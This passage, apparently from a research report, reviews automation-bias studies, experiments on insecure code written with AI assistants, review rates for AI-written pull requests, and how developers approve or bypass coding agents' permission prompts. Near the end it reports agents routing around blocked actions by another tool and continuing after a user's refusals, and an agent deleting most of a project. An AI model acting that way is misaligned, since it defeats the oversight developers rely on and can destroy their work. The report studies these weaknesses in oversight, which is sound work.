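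Still, the students with the aid did better overall, so the experiment is a poor argument against using such aids. It does show that a person working with one may catch few of its mistakes.

The aid announced 94% of events, and 94% of its instructions were correct, but students put both figures at about 82%. Many followed it anyway, so too high an opinion of the aid does not explain these errors. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. They had in effect given it that responsibility, contrary to what they had been told.

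People may follow bad advice because they never look at the other evidence, because they look at it but discount it, or because they look at it without taking it in. In the last case, a developer might read a command in a prompt, approve it, and be unable to say a moment later what it was.

### Instructions, colleagues and experience

An obvious remedy is to tell people to check. Skitka tried several versions of this with 144 students, some working alone and others in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions and another that they must. A third group learned about the two typical errors, missing events the aid didn't announce and following its wrong instructions, and how to avoid them. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

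The word "Verify", the order to check and the presence of a second person made no difference. Only the lesson about typical errors helped, reducing the number of wrong instructions that people followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reached the same conclusions when they published the work in 2000.

The result for pairs has two possible explanations. The second person also had arithmetic problems to solve, and Skitka cites earlier research in which people made less effort in a group than alone. This is a reason to be cautious about counting a colleague's later review of the code as a second check on its packages, since each person may assume that the other has checked them.

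In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the field, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results support this if "prevent" means "eliminate", but a lesson that cuts one kind of error by a third seems well worth giving. They also found complacency and automation bias in both experts and beginners, and argued that the two have much the same cause, which is where people direct their attention.

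Evidence from medicine also suggests that expertise gives only partial protection. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) found that wrong recommendations from a decision aid made radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience.

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested whether making professional pilots more accountable for their performance in simulated flights would lead them to check the automation more. It had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check more, but the researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiment. The feeling may not have caused the checking, since careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. A company that tells its developers they will answer for whatever their agents install should therefore not assume that the developers will start reading the project pages.

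### Trust that fits the machine

Too much checking wastes time and too little lets errors through, so people should rely on a machine as much as its reliability justifies. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call relying on automation too much "misuse" and neglecting automation that would have helped "disuse".

False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and they often occur because designers did not consider how rare the real danger is. If one package in 2,000 is dangerous, and a scanner flags every dangerous package but also 1% of the harmless ones, about 20 of every 21 alerts will be false, and developers may start to ignore them.

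Parasuraman and Riley use "abuse" to mean automating a job without considering how well people can do the tasks left to them, so that the person's role becomes a by-product of the automation. A permission prompt can be an example if the person has to approve an action with nothing to base the decision on.

Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behavior. A developer with a deadline may distrust an agent and still rely on it by approving its command.

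They then describe three aspects of appropriate trust. Calibration is how well a person's trust matches what the machine can do. Resolution is how much trust changes when the machine's ability changes. Specificity is how far a person's trust applies to particular functions or moments rather than to the machine as a whole.

Specificity may be the most useful of these ideas for coding agents. The agents that Sharma and colleagues tested kept versions current in Python but not in GitHub Actions. A developer who trusts such an agent to the same moderate degree everywhere will check too much in Python and too little in GitHub Actions.

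To judge precisely how far to trust a machine, people need to know what it does, how it works and what it is for. Developers may know only that the packages the agent chose have worked so far. If they assume that the agent examines a project before installing it, they are guessing about how it works, and Shan's trials suggest that the guess is wrong.

### Prompts that people stop seeing

People can also stop noticing a warning because they see it repeatedly, even if they have no opinion about the machine that shows it. This loss of attention, called habituation, is a well-known problem with security warnings.

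In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues asked people to respond to the same pop-up repeatedly, then changed its text. With an ordinary pop-up, people who had seen it many times were only about a third as likely to respond to the change as people who had seen it a few times. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (2015), Anderson and colleagues looked for the same effect in brain activity. Activity in areas that process vision dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning, and fell further after that.

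People don't ignore all warnings equally, though. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million warnings shown by Chrome and Firefox. When the browser could not confirm a website's identity, Chrome users continued to the site 70% of the time and Firefox users 33%. In both browsers, people ignored fewer than a quarter of the warnings about malware and phishing. So whether people heed a warning depends on its design and subject as well as on how often they see it.

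An agent's permission prompts are probably more like the identity warnings, since they are frequent, look alike and are nearly always harmless. Careful people become habituated too, because they see as many prompts as careless people do. A developer who reads the first ten prompts closely may well find nothing wrong in any of them, and so be less likely to read the fiftieth closely.

### When skipping a check is reasonable

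Some skipped checks are reasonable. Complacency means monitoring a machine less closely than its error rate warrants, so to identify it, researchers must first decide how much monitoring is warranted. A person who sensibly checks a very reliable machine only occasionally will still miss some failures, so a missed failure alone doesn't prove complacency. Moray and Inagaki made this objection to complacency research in 2000.

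In *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Herley argued on economic grounds that people who ignore security advice are often behaving reasonably, because everyone who follows it has to make an effort every day, while only a few of them would otherwise have suffered a loss. For instance, virtually all warnings about websites' identities appeared to be false alarms.

The same reasoning applies to packages and commands. A check pays only if

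q × d × L > c

where q is the chance that the item is dangerous, d is the chance that the check detects the danger, L is the loss that the check would prevent, and c is the cost of checking. Suppose that a malicious package would cost 40 hours of work and that a quick look would catch half of all such packages. If one package in 2,000 is malicious, the look is worth 1/2,000 × 0.5 × 40 hours, or 36 seconds. If it is one in 10,000, the look is worth only 7.2 seconds. These values are purely illustrative.

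Churilov's data allow a very rough estimate of the real risk from slopsquatting alone. If we count only the one invented name known to have hosted malware, the risk would be between one in 46,000 and one in 63,000 per suggested package. With the same values for d and L, a check would be worth one to two seconds of a developer's time. If all the uninspected packages were also malicious, the risk would be between one in 2,000 and one in 2,800, and a check would be worth 26 to 36 seconds.

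Even on the worse assumption, spending a minute checking every package would not be worthwhile as a defence against this danger alone. But the same check also protects against other problems, including ordinary mistakes such as installing `tabula` instead of `tabula-py`. If one package in 50 is the wrong one, the mistake wastes 20 minutes, and reading the description catches it nine times out of ten, then each check saves about 22 more seconds on average. Common small mistakes can therefore justify nearly as much checking as rare disasters do.

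The formula also shows why it makes little sense to check every package equally. A package the developer has used for years has a low q, while an unfamiliar one that appeared last week has a much higher q and may be worth several minutes of checking. The kind of check matters too, because confirming that a package exists is quick but has a d close to zero once an attacker has registered the name.

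Developers have little chance of learning from experience how often packages are malicious or how often a check catches them. If one in 2,000 packages were malicious, a developer whose tools suggest 30 packages a month would encounter a malicious one about every five and a half years. A check that catches half of them would find one about every 11 years, and in the meantime checking would seem pointless. The malicious packages that got through might not correct this impression, because a developer whose password is stolen may never learn how the attacker got it.

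### When somebody else bears the loss

The calculation above assumes that the person who checks also suffers the loss, but much of the loss may fall on an employer or on the people who use the software. The table below gives the longest check worth doing, again assuming that it catches half of the dangerous packages.

| Chance that the package is dangerous | Loss of 40 hours, all borne by the developer | Developer's own share is 2 hours | Total loss of 4,000 hours, including users' losses |
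|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2,000 | 36 seconds | 1.8 seconds | 1 hour |
| 1 in 10,000 | 7.2 seconds | 0.36 seconds | 12 minutes |

Suppose a malicious package takes up 2 hours of the developer's time and 3,998 hours of other people's. A check longer than two seconds isn't worthwhile for the developer alone, but even an hour-long check could be worthwhile for everyone combined. A developer who skips a one-minute check may therefore have judged their own interests correctly. Reminders about the risk won't change that judgement unless the developer cares about other people's losses, as many do, or is held responsible for them.

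An employer can also affect how hard it is for developers to check. The company pays for a salaried developer's time, but the developer has to meet the deadline. If the schedule leaves no time for checks, doing them makes the deadline harder to meet, even when the company would benefit from them.

### Inattention or a sensible choice?

The experiments fit this account only partly. In the 1992 study, people who supervised a computer that missed seven faults in sixteen had a strong reason to watch the meters, but they still caught few of its misses. The group whose computer varied in reliability caught many more without doing significantly worse on the other tasks, so it seems people could pay closer attention with little or no harm to their other work. Skitka's students also gained nothing obvious from leaving the gauges to the aid, since they followed the target no more accurately than the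 students who had no aid.

On the other hand, the students in Skitka's experiments were working for course credit and could not cause a real crash, so they lost almost nothing by making an error. In the 1992 study, the experimenters had asked participants to focus on the other tasks, so some of them may have been following instructions.

If people skipped checks only because they had decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, they should check more when the stakes rise. Making pilots accountable was meant to raise the stakes but had no significant effect, though accountability may not feel very serious in a simulator. Habituation is even harder to explain as a choice, because people can't weigh up a change they haven't noticed. People probably skip some checks by choice and get others wrong without meaning to. Developers may decide that a project's page isn't worth a minute of their time,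 and misread a command that they did mean to read.

### From the cockpit to the terminal

Research on AI advice still uses much of the older vocabulary. Mehrotra (2024) reviews work on appropriate trust in AI, and *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* applies Lee and See's ideas to how people rely on AI agents when time is short. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that over-reliance can erode a person's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. However, applying the percentages from simulators directly to software would be a mistake.

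The clearest difference is that participants in the 1992 study had ten seconds to spot a fault, whereas a permission prompt usually waits for an answer, so a developer can search the web, ask a colleague or come back later. The half-hour limit on watching a quiet display has little relevance to prompts, because they interrupt people instead of relying on them to notice something. It applies better to a developer who watches an agent work without prompts.

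Checking is also harder for developers than it was for the students, who could check the aid by glancing at gauges that were always right. A developer has to leave the prompt and open a project's page, which takes longer, and the page might be misleading because an attacker can write a convincing description. People who ignore a reliable gauge on the same screen seem unlikely to look for less reliable evidence elsewhere.

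Dangerous packages are much rarer than the failures in these experiments. Skitka's aid failed to announce 6 of every 100 events, and the computer in the 1992 study missed at least 2 of every 16 faults. Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that complacency could still limit performance with a machine between 99% and 100% reliable, but they did not test one. At that level of reliability, it is also harder to say that a person should have watched more closely.

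The finding that the word "Verify" didn't help seems most likely to carry over to AI tools, because it depends little on flying. Many of these tools display a similar reminder that their answers may contain mistakes. Like the students' warning, it is always there and doesn't indicate which answer is wrong.

It is reasonable to check less when a mistake can be undone, because undoing it reduces the loss. If an agent installs a useless package or breaks a project's files, the developer can usually reverse the change in a few minutes. But developers can only undo damage that they notice and that stays on the machine. Removing a malicious package does not recover a password that its install script has already sent to an attacker.

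## What studies of developers using coding assistants found

The simulator experiments suggest that people working with a usually reliable assistant will miss many of its mistakes. Since 2022, researchers have studied developers more directly by giving them a coding assistant and inspecting the code they hand in. Most of these studies measured flaws in code rather than the choice of packages, but they also show how much developers thought about security when an assistant did part of the work.

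### The first experiments

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which 47 people, mostly students, had up to two hours for a set of short security-related tasks. The researchers randomly chose 33 of them to get an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, and the other 14 worked without one. Everyone could search the web and install any library.

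| Task | Secure answers with the assistant | Secure answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Open files only inside one directory (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Add an entry to a database (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | 21% | 14% |

The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks, but on every task its members rated their own answers as more secure, on average, than the other group rated theirs. Within the assisted group, people who trusted the assistant less were more likely to give secure answers.

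The evidence is weaker than the paper's summary suggests when it calls the assisted group's code significantly less secure. Some of the simple comparisons were statistically significant. But when the researchers adjusted for security training, student status and years of programming, none of the five differences remained significant after correction for testing several tasks, and the pooled result narrowly missed the usual threshold (p = 0.056). The unassisted group had only 14 people, so each person accounts for about seven percentage points of that group's results.

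Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found little harm. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C, and half the students had an assistant based on another Codex model. The paper concludes that the assisted students produced severe security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the others'. The 10% is a tolerance the researchers chose, not an increase they measured. Severe bugs were less common per line of code in the assisted group.

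The result depends on the unit, though, because the assisted students wrote more lines. Adding up the paper's counts for the 11 functions gives 1.96 severe bugs per working function with the assistant and 1.81 without it, a difference of 8%. ("Working" here means only that the function compiled. The paper's own totals do not match the sum of its rows, but they give a similar difference of 6%.)

Students in the assisted group wrote 60% of the lines of code themselves, and those lines contained 63% of the bugs, so the assistant's code was about as buggy as theirs. The assistant could still introduce particular mistakes, such as a common memory bug that the researchers traced to a suggestion in 17 of the 24 affected programs.

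In *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023) had 25 people, again mostly students, solve one C problem with Copilot and another without it. On the easier problem, the median security score was 82 out of 100 both with and without Copilot. On the harder one, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). If the difference is real, the researchers have a plausible explanation, which is that people struggling to get a program to work stop paying attention to security, while the quality of Copilot's suggestions doesn't depend on how much the user is struggling.

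### Why the three experiments disagree

All three experiments were small, so they might have disagreed by chance. Asare and colleagues point out that each also tested a different tool. The choice of tasks may matter more, because the three studies roughly agree on C. Two of them used only C, and the one C task in the study by Perry and colleagues showed no clear harm either.

The studies also differed in how freely participants could choose third-party code. Sandoval and colleagues supplied a file that already listed its libraries, and Asare and colleagues supplied helper functions. Perry and colleagues left the choice open, and of the three studies, only theirs found harm. The freedom to choose can't fully explain that harm, because their assisted group also did worse on the file and database tasks, where the flaws were in the code and not in a library.

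All three assistants ran on Codex models, which are now several generations old, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest. The way people used them may be a better guide to how people use assistants today.

### Accepting first and checking later

Programmers sometimes accept a suggestion before deciding whether they approve of it. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) asked 21 programmers to watch recordings of themselves using Copilot and label what they had been doing at each moment. One label, "deferring thought for later", describes accepting a suggestion without fully checking it but planning to check it afterwards. Programmers may do this because accepted code appears in colour, which makes it easier to read, or because they want to see several lines together before judging any of them.

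Measuring checking time only until the programmer accepts a suggestion misses any checking done afterwards. When the researchers used the programmers' own labels, their estimate of the time spent dealing with Copilot nearly doubled. A quick acceptance is therefore poor evidence of carelessness, at least if the programmer does check the code later. One participant in the study by Perry and colleagues said, "I will test this later but I'll trust my AI for now".

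Developers can often wait to check code, because it does no damage until someone runs it, but checking a package after an agent has installed it may be too late.

### Professionals who knew that security counted

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, recruited 44 professional developers through a freelancing website because students in an experiment may care less about security than people who program for a living. Each developer did two Java tasks, one with Copilot and one without. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to let a desktop program count the unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox using OAuth, a standard way to grant such access without sharing a password. The researchers told all participants that they would judge the programs on security as well as function.

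Copilot helped developers get programs working. Every connection program worked, but developers with Copilot finished in 14 minutes on average, compared with 26 minutes for those without it. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

No program was fully secure, with or without Copilot. None of the connection programs checked that the server's certificate matched its address, so an attacker with a certificate for some other site could have impersonated the server. Most developers also used an outdated version of the encryption protocol or didn't specify a version (18 of 22 with Copilot and 19 of 22 without it).

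Because nobody passed, the pass rate doesn't show which group did better. The counts of individual mistakes are more informative, and they barely differ between the two conditions.

Only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their requests to Copilot, and five of those had copied the wording from the task description. The other two raised it deliberately. One asked Copilot to review a finished program, received some useful advice and then stopped without acting on it. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first answer to that developer contained all three of the connection mistakes found in the study, including code that would accept any certificate. When the developer asked it to double-check, Copilot corrected the certificate mistake.

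More participants could have benefited from asking Copilot for a security review. After the experiment, the researchers added this request to the 38 conversations they still had. Copilot corrected 13 of the 14 outdated or unspecified protocol versions and 42% of the missing address checks. But it never flagged several of the Gmail mistakes, so a developer who saw a few corrections could have become too confident in the rest of the code.

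Most of the developers were confident anyway that their solutions were secure. After each task, they rated how far they agreed that they had solved it securely. They disagreed in only 11 of the 88 cases, three with Copilot and eight without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and some of the eight disagreements may have been because the program didn't work.

Copilot was running GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and today's models may well make fewer of these mistakes unprompted. The finding that the developers didn't mention security is less likely to be out of date, since it doesn't depend on the model.

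### From preventing flaws to catching them

Developers can know about a danger and still not mention it to an assistant. In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 software engineers and then watched 14 of them work with Gemini CLI, a coding agent from Google. The engineers could choose between adding a feature that updates user profiles, setting up a new project and fixing a bug in file uploads. The task descriptions did not mention security, though the interview just before had been largely about it.

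According to most of the paper, none of the 14 engineers mentioned security in their first prompt, but in one passage the number who left it out is 12. Twelve is also the number who caught no unstated flaw, so the two counts may have been mixed up. Either way, most of these engineers had just discussed security and then asked only for code that worked.

Two engineers did catch flaws. One read the new profile feature and saw that it took the user's identity from the request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the agent, once it had finished, whether any security concerns remained. The agent mentioned denial-of-service attacks, in which someone floods a service with requests, and the engineer admitted not having thought of them.

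The researchers had divided the engineers into three cohorts by whether they started work before, during or after the period when AI tools became common. The two who caught flaws came from different cohorts, and the researchers concluded that cohort did not reliably predict success. The study can hardly settle this, because two successes are too few to compare three groups and nobody had more than five years' experience. Three of the six people in the "pre-AI" cohort had only two or three years' experience, which doesn't fit with starting work before 2022. One of those three was the engineer who asked about remaining concerns.

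Bappy and colleagues mainly argue that AI assistants move security thinking from writing code to reviewing it. Someone who writes the profile feature by hand has to decide where the user's identity comes from, and may then wonder who could forge it. Someone who asks an agent for the feature doesn't have to make that decision, and will discover the problem only by reading the code closely. Bappy and colleagues call the first kind of thinking preventive and the second reactive. They attribute the change mainly to the tools' design, which encourages people to describe what the code should do. They also cite an experiment by Serafini and colleagues in which security prompts and warnings reduced the use of insecure code.

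The same account fits packages well, since a developer who reviews an agent's work no longer has to compare several libraries and choose one.

However, the study didn't observe the engineers working without AI, so the evidence for a shift comes from their memories, which differed. One said, "I used to think through edge cases more", and another said, "I do the same things I always did." Developers may also have done little preventive thinking before these tools existed, since participants in the experiment by Acar and colleagues from that time seldom mentioned security.

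### Whether anyone reviews the code later

Reactive security might still be adequate if the review were thorough. One of the engineers relied on this, saying, "That's what code review is for." The developer need not do the review, since many projects expect a colleague to read a pull request before it is merged.

Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, measured how often accepted pull requests in popular GitHub projects had no recorded comment or review from any person except the author. The share was 79.0% for pull requests that people submitted with an AI's help and 19.8% for those written without AI. The gap was widest for authors with no earlier code in the project, although one would expect maintainers to read newcomers' work most carefully. Among these authors' accepted pull requests, 87% of those submitted with AI help had no recorded review by another person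 (about 80% in the paper's abstract), compared with 23% of those written without it.

These numbers probably exaggerate the problem. Gao and colleagues suggest that people may use AI for easier changes, which need less discussion, and they did not compare changes of similar difficulty. They also checked who had earlier code in a project only once, just before its first AI-assisted pull request, so a developer who joined the team a week later would always count as an outsider.

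The account used to submit the work also affects how much human review is recorded. Of 4,751 accepted pull requests that agents submitted under their own accounts, only 83 had no human comment or review. The commenter may be the person who set the agent to work, who would count as a separate reviewer. If that person submits the agent's work under their own name, they count as the author, and their reading of the code is not recorded.

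*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in open-source projects for AI research. The share of pull requests with a formal review by someone other than the author was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors caused it. Among the contributors who submitted the most, the share with such a review was below 30%.

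*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that pull requests written by agents were slightly more likely to have a recorded review than those written by people in the same projects, but the reviewer was often another AI.

| Who reviewed, among pull requests with a review | Written by an agent | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Only AI agents | 57.6% | 52.9% |
| People and AI agents | 34.3% | 21.9% |
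| Only people | 8.1% | 25.2% |

Since 71% of the agents' pull requests had some review, these percentages imply that about 30% of all the agents' pull requests had a recorded review involving a person. For pull requests written by people, the figure was at most about a third. The two kinds therefore hardly differ in how often a person took part, but they differ more in what that person did. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on people's pull requests.

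None of these studies can detect someone who reads a change carefully and accepts it without comment. But they show that a developer can't assume a colleague will comment on an agent's choice of package, or even that the reviewer will be a person.

### What reviewers notice

When people do review AI-written code, they seem to review it carefully. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. However, the extra rounds may only mean that the code needed more fixing.

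In an eye-tracking experiment, *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) asked 32 practitioners from 20 organisations to review four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool, and varied which passages they labelled between participants. Participants looked at code for longer when it had the label, by up to 60% for the more complex passages. Their eyes moved across the code in steps of about the same length with or without the label, which the researchers take as a sign that participants read the labelled code no more thoroughly.

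The result counts against the idea that people automatically accept AI code without checking it. Still, these participants knew their eyes were being tracked, had about 77 lines to read, and could see from a highlighted label which part came from an AI. A tired developer reviewing a large pull request may have none of these aids to attention. Khojah and colleagues also chose not to measure how many of the planted faults people found, so it is unclear whether the extra time did any good.

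*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined security fixes that agents wrote for real projects and concluded that reviewers often accepted patches with recurring weaknesses while rejecting others over minor issues. Reviewers may find an unclear description easier to spot than a vulnerability. But *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that review records show little about how individual reviewers judge AI-written changes, so the reasons remain uncertain.

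Pull request review usually happens after the agent has installed any new packages, so even an excellent review protects the product's users more than the developer.

### Do developers look up the packages?

None of the five experiments that inspected people's code counted how often developers opened the project page of a package the assistant had named. Mozannar and colleagues had a label for "looking up documentation", but it covered any outside source, including Stack Overflow.

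The message-signing task set by Perry and colleagues comes closest to testing what happens when developers leave the choice of package to AI, because its security depended largely on the choice of library. The assistant often used libraries whose own documentation warns that they are insecure. One participant received code with a missing import line, worked out from the error message that it needed a library called `ecdsa`, tested that the code gave correct results and submitted it, but the answer was insecure. The most common flaw in this task was a weak source of random numbers, which came with the library. An ordinary test of the program's output would not have revealed this flaw, but the warning in the documentation might have.

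The use of a library could even make people less suspicious. Another participant's reason for trusting the assistant was that "it used library functions".

People who worked without the assistant did not choose much better. Weak random numbers were the only security mistake in 64% of their answers and 61% of the assisted group's. The assisted group had fewer secure answers partly because more of its answers didn't run or were impossible to assess. Among the answers the researchers could assess, 1 of 21 was secure with the assistant and 3 of 12 without it, but these samples are too small to show much.

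The assistant did not always choose the library. The paper reports that about half of the assistant's users named one in at least one prompt, although some were repeating the assistant's earlier output.

A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give developers a task for which the assistant recommends `tabula`, record whether they open its PyPI page before installing it, and compare them with developers who have to find a package themselves. The comparison group is needed because many developers skipped such checks before they had assistants.

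### Old neglect or new harm?

AI assistants may reveal an existing neglect of security rather than cause it. The strongest support comes from the study by Mousavi and colleagues, in which professionals made nearly the same mistakes with and without Copilot. In the study by Sandoval and colleagues, students also wrote bugs at about the same rate as their assistant. If developers already neglected security, getting them to return to their former habits would not achieve much.

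Before coding assistants, some of developers' protection came from chance rather than good habits. In Perry and colleagues' file task, participants who wrote secure answers tended either to know the solution already or to come across it while searching the web. The researchers suspect that participants with the assistant searched less. A developer who lets a chatbot name a package can likewise miss warnings they would have come across while searching.

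Developers who already neglected security checks can also do more damage when an assistant helps them produce more code. Mousavi and colleagues found that developers were no more likely to write a secure Gmail program without Copilot than with it, but only 10 of the programs written without Copilot worked, compared with 20 written with it. A program that doesn't work is unlikely to reach users, so Copilot in effect doubled the number of insecure programs that could. Sandoval and colleagues found 443 severe bugs in the assisted students' compiling functions and 306 in the other students', mainly because the assisted students had completed a third more functions. Similarly, a developer who has never read project pages takes on more risk if an agent lets them add twice as many packages.

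## How developers approve the commands that agents ask to run

A developer who never opens a project's page can still keep a bad package out if the agent asks before installing it. This safeguard works only if the permission prompt still appears and the developer can tell from it what is about to happen, and by 2026 neither was a safe assumption.

### What a prompt shows and what it hides

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) examines 15 production agent systems that ask for approval while they work, and most of them ask about a single command or call at a time. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks about each Bash (terminal) command it wants to run. Some tools offer more than a yes or no. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person edit an action before approving it.

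The command shown in an approval prompt may reveal very little about what will run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains. The paper also cites `cargo build`, the usual command for compiling a Rust program. The prompt shows only those two harmless-looking words, but if one of the project's dependencies is malicious, its build script can read the developer's login key for other machines and change the terminal's start-up settings. A prompt for `pip install` at least shows the package's name, but not the code that may run during installation.

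Long commands cause the opposite problem. In one case that Zhong and colleagues reproduce, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to replace one word in a file. The approval prompt showed a small program, written on one line, that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. Reading the program took more effort than changing the word by hand would have.

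Developers have usually not thought about a command before the agent asks to run it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) used a model to classify who made the decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it, such as which commands to run.

Approving a command can therefore permit more than the developer expects, and an agent may still reach the same result another way after a refusal. Zhong and colleagues describe agents that could not open a file with their built-in reading tool and read it with the terminal command `cat` instead. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed a developer who had refused several of Codex's requests in a mode where it was supposed to ask. After a while Codex stopped asking and continued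 another way, and the developer couldn't tell whether it was respecting the refusals. Salerno and colleagues note that developers often want an agent to look for another way, but refusing one command doesn't show whether the developer objects to that command or to the whole approach.

### How allow-rules accumulate

Most people would like an agent to stop asking for permission to run the same tests repeatedly. Many prompts offer that option, and accepting it saves an allow-rule. The rule has to cover more than the exact command because otherwise it would rarely apply again. The tool's designers decide how much more it covers.

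When a developer permanently approves a command in OpenCode, another coding agent, a table of about 130 entries determines how many words of the command the saved rule keeps, according to *Harness Engineering* (2026). A language model generated the table. Permanently approving one `git commit` command creates the rule `git commit *`, which covers every later commit. In the Codex example, the prompt offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place, so a developer who accepted the offer while approving a one-word change could also have approved many later edits. A similar rule, `pip install *`, would let an agent install any package.

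Rules for interpreters, the programs that run code in a given language, are broader still. *Scanning the Harness* (Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Claude Code rule `Bash(python:*)` does not restrict which Python program the agent may run. A developer may add the rule just to let the agent run a project's own scripts, but it also allows Python programs that delete files, install packages or start any other command.

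Such rules are common. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created an allow-rule for shell commands by hand, and that this share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It adds that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had interpreter rules that amount to nearly the same thing. It does not specify whether these two figures are percentages of all active users, which would mean that almost everyone with a hand-made rule allowed practically any command, or only of the users with such a rule, which would mean that about a quarter of all active users did.

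Many people go further and turn the prompts off. According to the same announcement, 62% of users had used bypass mode, which removes the prompts, or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

Developers also publish these settings, and others copy them. Kapner and colleagues scanned 2,660 public GitHub repositories with agent setups and found that 67 of them (2.5%) had settings that gave agents broad permission to run code. This is far below Anthropic's figures, probably in part because most people keep their personal rules on their own machines. A more common problem was naming a package to run without fixing its version. This occurred in 24.5% of the 1,063 setups that used MCP, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, typically with a command such as `npx -y @scope/server`. Someone who adopts such a setup accepts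 both a stranger's choice of package and whatever version the command fetches. The researchers examined only the files, though, and the effect also depends on the agent and its other settings.

Even specialists can misjudge what a rule allows. Kapner and colleagues at first counted rules for `find`, a file-search command, as permission to run any program, because `find` can start other programs. The separate script that checked their scanner gave the same result. But Claude Code excludes that use of `find` from such rules, so the researchers had to withdraw 62 findings. They had overestimated what the rule allowed, whereas someone who reads `Bash(python:*)` as "run my scripts" underestimates it.

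A rule can also stay in effect after the developer no longer needs it. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of Cursor, a code editor with an agent, who turned off its protection against deletion so that the agent could remove duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project.

Writing rules more deliberately may not be enough. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules that participants wrote in advance blocked less overreach than asking them about each action or having a model review the actions. One reason may be that participants set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent tried to act. They then approved most of the overreaching actions.

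### What a 97% approval rate means

People who still see permission prompts in Claude Code approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's August announcement. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for a task. Anthropic concludes that many users approve commands by reflex.

The 97% approval rate is weak evidence that developers review commands carelessly, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a reviewer who rejected every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%. Users reject about 3%, so many of their refusals presumably concern something other than danger, such as a slow or unwanted approach.

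Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported an approval rate of 93%, so the share of rejected prompts has fallen from 7% to 3%. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed fewer commands worth rejecting.

The contrast with plans is more informative, since it suggests that users do object when they have an opinion. But plans probably deserve more objections, because a plan covers a whole task and users make most of the decisions about what to do. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for a change. To tell whether people overlook danger in prompts, researchers need to know which prompts people should have refused.

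### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested this with 1,053 people hired through a research company. They knew that they were in a coding study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

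The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a classifier (a model that judges each action) replaces the prompts. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The announcement also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands a tester had approved, and that testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

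| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 937 (89.0%) for the classifier alone.

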